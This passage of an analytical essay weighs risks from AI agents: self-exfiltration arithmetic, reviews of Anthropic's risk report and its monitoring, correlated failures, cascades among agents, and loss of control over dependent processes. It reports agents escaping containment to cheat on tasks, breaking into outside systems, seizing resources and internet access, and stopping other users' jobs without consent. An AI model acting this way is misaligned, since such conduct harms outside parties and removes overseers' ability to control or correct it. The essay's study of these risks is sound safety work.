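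On this view, greater reliability removes a protection against an agent with a wrong goal. Suppose such an agent needs to get 50 steps right to copy itself to a server its owner doesn't control. If it has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't retry, it succeeds about 8% of the time; at 99.5%, it succeeds about 78% of the time. The same tenfold reduction in errors would also make it much better at ordinary work such as bookkeeping. So even near-total competence would not by itself make broad scope safe.

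The calculation assumes that the agent has such a goal and keeps pursuing it for 50 steps. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligent systems to do this, while the "Hot Mess" results suggest that today's models may fail to keep pursuing one goal through a long task. Neither settles what much more capable agents will do, because nobody can yet test a superintelligent system and the "Hot Mess" experiments measured consistency between runs, not within a single run.

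The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Hägele and colleagues make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. Their tasks had clear right answers. When tasks don't, developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, and a more capable model will do what is rewarded more reliably. For example, if developers reward a support agent for closing complaints instead of solving them, a better model will close more complaints that it hasn't solved. This kind of bias would remain even as variance shrank with ability, so the researchers want more work on badly specified goals.

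In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. This view of current models seems fair for agents doing ordinary work, where carelessness explains most of the known deletions. It is harder to apply to the agents that escaped containment this year to cheat on their tasks, because they pursued a goal their developers had rewarded, using means their developers had forbidden.

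### Why reviewers currently consider the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The report lists limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

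In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

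The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. A wider search also provides some reassurance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after Claude models broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. However, an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four known incidents.

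If limited ability is the main protection, it is temporary. The report covered models up to mid-July. If time horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, they have more than doubled since then. The official rating has already changed once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible".

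In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR much more access for this review. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### From a local failure to a catastrophe

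No known failure of a general agent has caused a catastrophe, whether through an accident or a wrong goal. People have seen the early steps of three routes that could lead to one:

| Route | Steps already observed | No known case so far |
|---|---|---|
| One fault in many copies | All of Waymo's cars needed a recall for the same faults | General agents that fail together across many essential services |
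| A cascade among agents | Teams of agents ignored or worsened problems in experiments, and groups of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems | A failure that spreads from company to company through their agents and does severe harm |
| Dependence that people can't reverse | AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure | An essential process that people tried to take back from AI and couldn't |

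### One fault in many copies

When many organisations use the same model, its consistent errors affect all of them, while its erratic errors happen at different times. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each have an agent that orders medicines, and each agent has a 1% chance of cancelling an important order each day. If the errors are independent, about ten pharmacies run short each day and can borrow from their neighbours. The chance that more than 30 run short on the same day is less than one in a million.

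If the errors all have one cause, such as a change to a supplier's order form, there are no cancellations on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, all 1,000 pharmacies cancel their orders and have nobody to borrow from. The average is still ten cancellations a day, so the average error rate is the same in both cases.

Partial correlation is more realistic. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ* between their failures, then

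variance of the number of failures = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

For the pharmacies, the typical day-to-day variation (the standard deviation) is about 3 failures when *ρ* is zero and about 22 when *ρ* is only 0.05. A correlation too weak to notice between two pharmacies can therefore greatly increase the variation in total failures across a thousand.

Using different models would help only as far as they make different mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. In one of the papers they cite, Goel and colleagues conclude that this undermines using AI to oversee AI. So a pharmacy chain that buys agents from three suppliers may have less protection than it thinks, especially if a fourth model checks the agents' orders. To find out how much less, the chain would have to compare the models'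 mistakes on its own orders.

Staged releases give little protection against a fault that every copy already has if an outside event triggers it everywhere at once. The changed order form would reach all the pharmacies on the same morning, however carefully they had introduced their agents.

### Cascades among agents

A cascade needs one mistake to cause others. A simple way to think about this borrows from the study of epidemics. Let

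*R* = (number of agents that rely on each result) × (chance that each one accepts a mistake and passes it on)

If each mistake causes an average of *R* further mistakes, and *R* is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) mistakes, including the first. If five agents rely on each result and each catches 90% of mistakes, *R* is 0.5 and the average total is two. If they catch only 70%, *R* is 1.5, and the number of mistakes can keep growing until something else stops it. Small changes in how well agents check one another's work can therefore have a large effect.

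*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team check less than an agent working alone. It compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which patients to treat for sepsis, using records made for the experiment. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

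Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The budget would cover treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both the treatment goal and the budget, and the agents had to choose between them.

Teams tended to choose money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So how safely a model behaves as a single agent, or as a team on one task, is a poor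 guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help because they assume somebody else will. Team members were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. This doesn't prove cause, because the researchers used another Claude model to label the behaviour and told it each run's outcome beforehand. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

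The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. More checking by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions were about safety, and neither did a group chat. The company with a purchasing agent, a payments agent and a stock agent should probably use both a specification and a safety lead, since each agent could otherwise do its own job properly without anyone checking that the combined result is safe.

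Agents that work for different people have further problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used four simulated settings, and chose requests that a current model could handle easily by itself, so that any shortfall would come from poor coordination. The coordinator did better in all four:

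- Agents for up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team that could exchange messages 30%, and a team that couldn't 7%. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent.
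- Agents for patients tried to get urgent appointments at a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In most of the team's failures, the agent that handled the patient already had all the facts.
- Personal assistants placed group orders and bookings. One user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in at most two-thirds of cases before it checked out.
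- Agents for four programmers competed to get their changes into a software release. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator.

These failures were often easy to fix. When software blocked the checkout until the assistant had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But each setting needed its own fix and someone able to impose it, and no one is in charge of all the agents that meet in an online market.

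Both studies show that agents often leave a problem alone or act before they have read a warning. In the formula, this raises the chance that a mistake gets passed on. But neither study shows a runaway cascade, and nobody has measured *R* for agents in real companies.

Better coordination would help prevent accidents, but it could make wrong goals more dangerous, because agents that seldom overlook each other's messages are also better at harmful tasks such as break-ins. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of the same name, describes how groups of OpenAI's agents worked together this summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. The post is advocacy, but Paliskara and colleagues also count the attack on Hugging Face and agents' takeover of a public wiki as serious harm by multi-agent systems, and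 note that those agents shared a goal.

### When people can't take a process back

People can usually stop a cascade or a shared fault if they can switch the agents off and do the work another way. The third route removes that option, and it can happen even when the agents are neither clever nor hostile.

Suppose a city's food wholesalers hand delivery planning to agents. At first they keep their 40 human planners, each of whom can arrange 200 deliveries a day, which covers the 8,000 the city needs. The agents do well, and two years later only five planners remain. The off switch still works, but anyone who uses it leaves 7,000 deliveries a day without a plan. Training new planners would take months, and the shops hold a few days' food. People have lost practical control of a process once

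time needed to resume the work > time the public can manage without it

Google's cooling system stays on the right side of this line because the ordinary controls take over at once. The wholesalers crossed it gradually by making staffing decisions that each saved money and that nobody thought of as decisions about AI safety.

Whether this counts as *loss of control* depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in laws, official reports and research papers and found no agreed one. Most describe people losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in what increasingly capable AI systems do. They disagree about whether the AI must be more intelligent than people, and whether people could later regain control. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and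 how hard it is to interrupt:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

Deleting PocketOS's database was at most a deviation. If the wholesalers' agents failed and the city went hungry for weeks, that would be a bounded loss of control.

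Stix and colleagues argue that either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could set off a loss of control once AI systems have enough resources, permissions and abilities. They call this condition a "state of vulnerability" and think society will probably reach it, because competition rewards companies and governments that give AI more access. If they are right, fixing wrong goals would not be enough, because an agent with the right goals could still malfunction and do great damage. They recommend least privilege and checking beforehand how a failure could spread to connected systems.

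Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities. They also leave out the gradual disempowerment of people because it is too uncertain, although it is the part of their subject closest to the wholesalers' problem. There is also little evidence on deep dependence. Pendleton and colleagues find that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure, which shows that organisations are starting to rely on it, but not that they can no longer manage without it.

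### Evidence that would shift the balance

Wrong goals would become a greater worry than accidents if agents' failures tended to serve the same end. Researchers could test for this by collecting 1,000 harmful failures from varied tasks and working out what each would have achieved if the agent's actions had succeeded. If the failures were mostly accidents, few would give the agent more access or weaken people's oversight of it. If half of them did, and the share rose with the models' ability, that would be strong evidence of a shared aim, even if each agent misbehaved only rarely. This test would avoid the main weakness of the "Hot Mess" measure, which counts rare misbehaviour as incoherent whatever its purpose.

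The low-risk rating would be more reassuring if reviewers could base it on safeguards. An outside group could train models to misbehave, mix them with ordinary ones and see whether a company's monitoring caught them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Repeating that assessment for each new generation of models, with misbehaving ones planted among them, would show whether safeguards improve as fast as the models do.

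Companies could measure the other risks without waiting for a disaster. Those that use the same model could pool their error logs to estimate *ρ*, and check whether it falls when they switch some agents to a different model. To estimate *R*, they could place a false invoice in a simulated supply chain and count how many agents accept it and pass it on. If *R* stayed well below 1 as they added more agents, large cascades would be much less likely.

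The best test of dependence is a drill in which the wholesalers switch off their agents for a day, four times a year, and record how many deliveries people manage to plan. If that number fell from 8,000 to 6,000 and then to 4,000, they would know they were losing the ability to take the work back, and would still have enough planners to train new ones.
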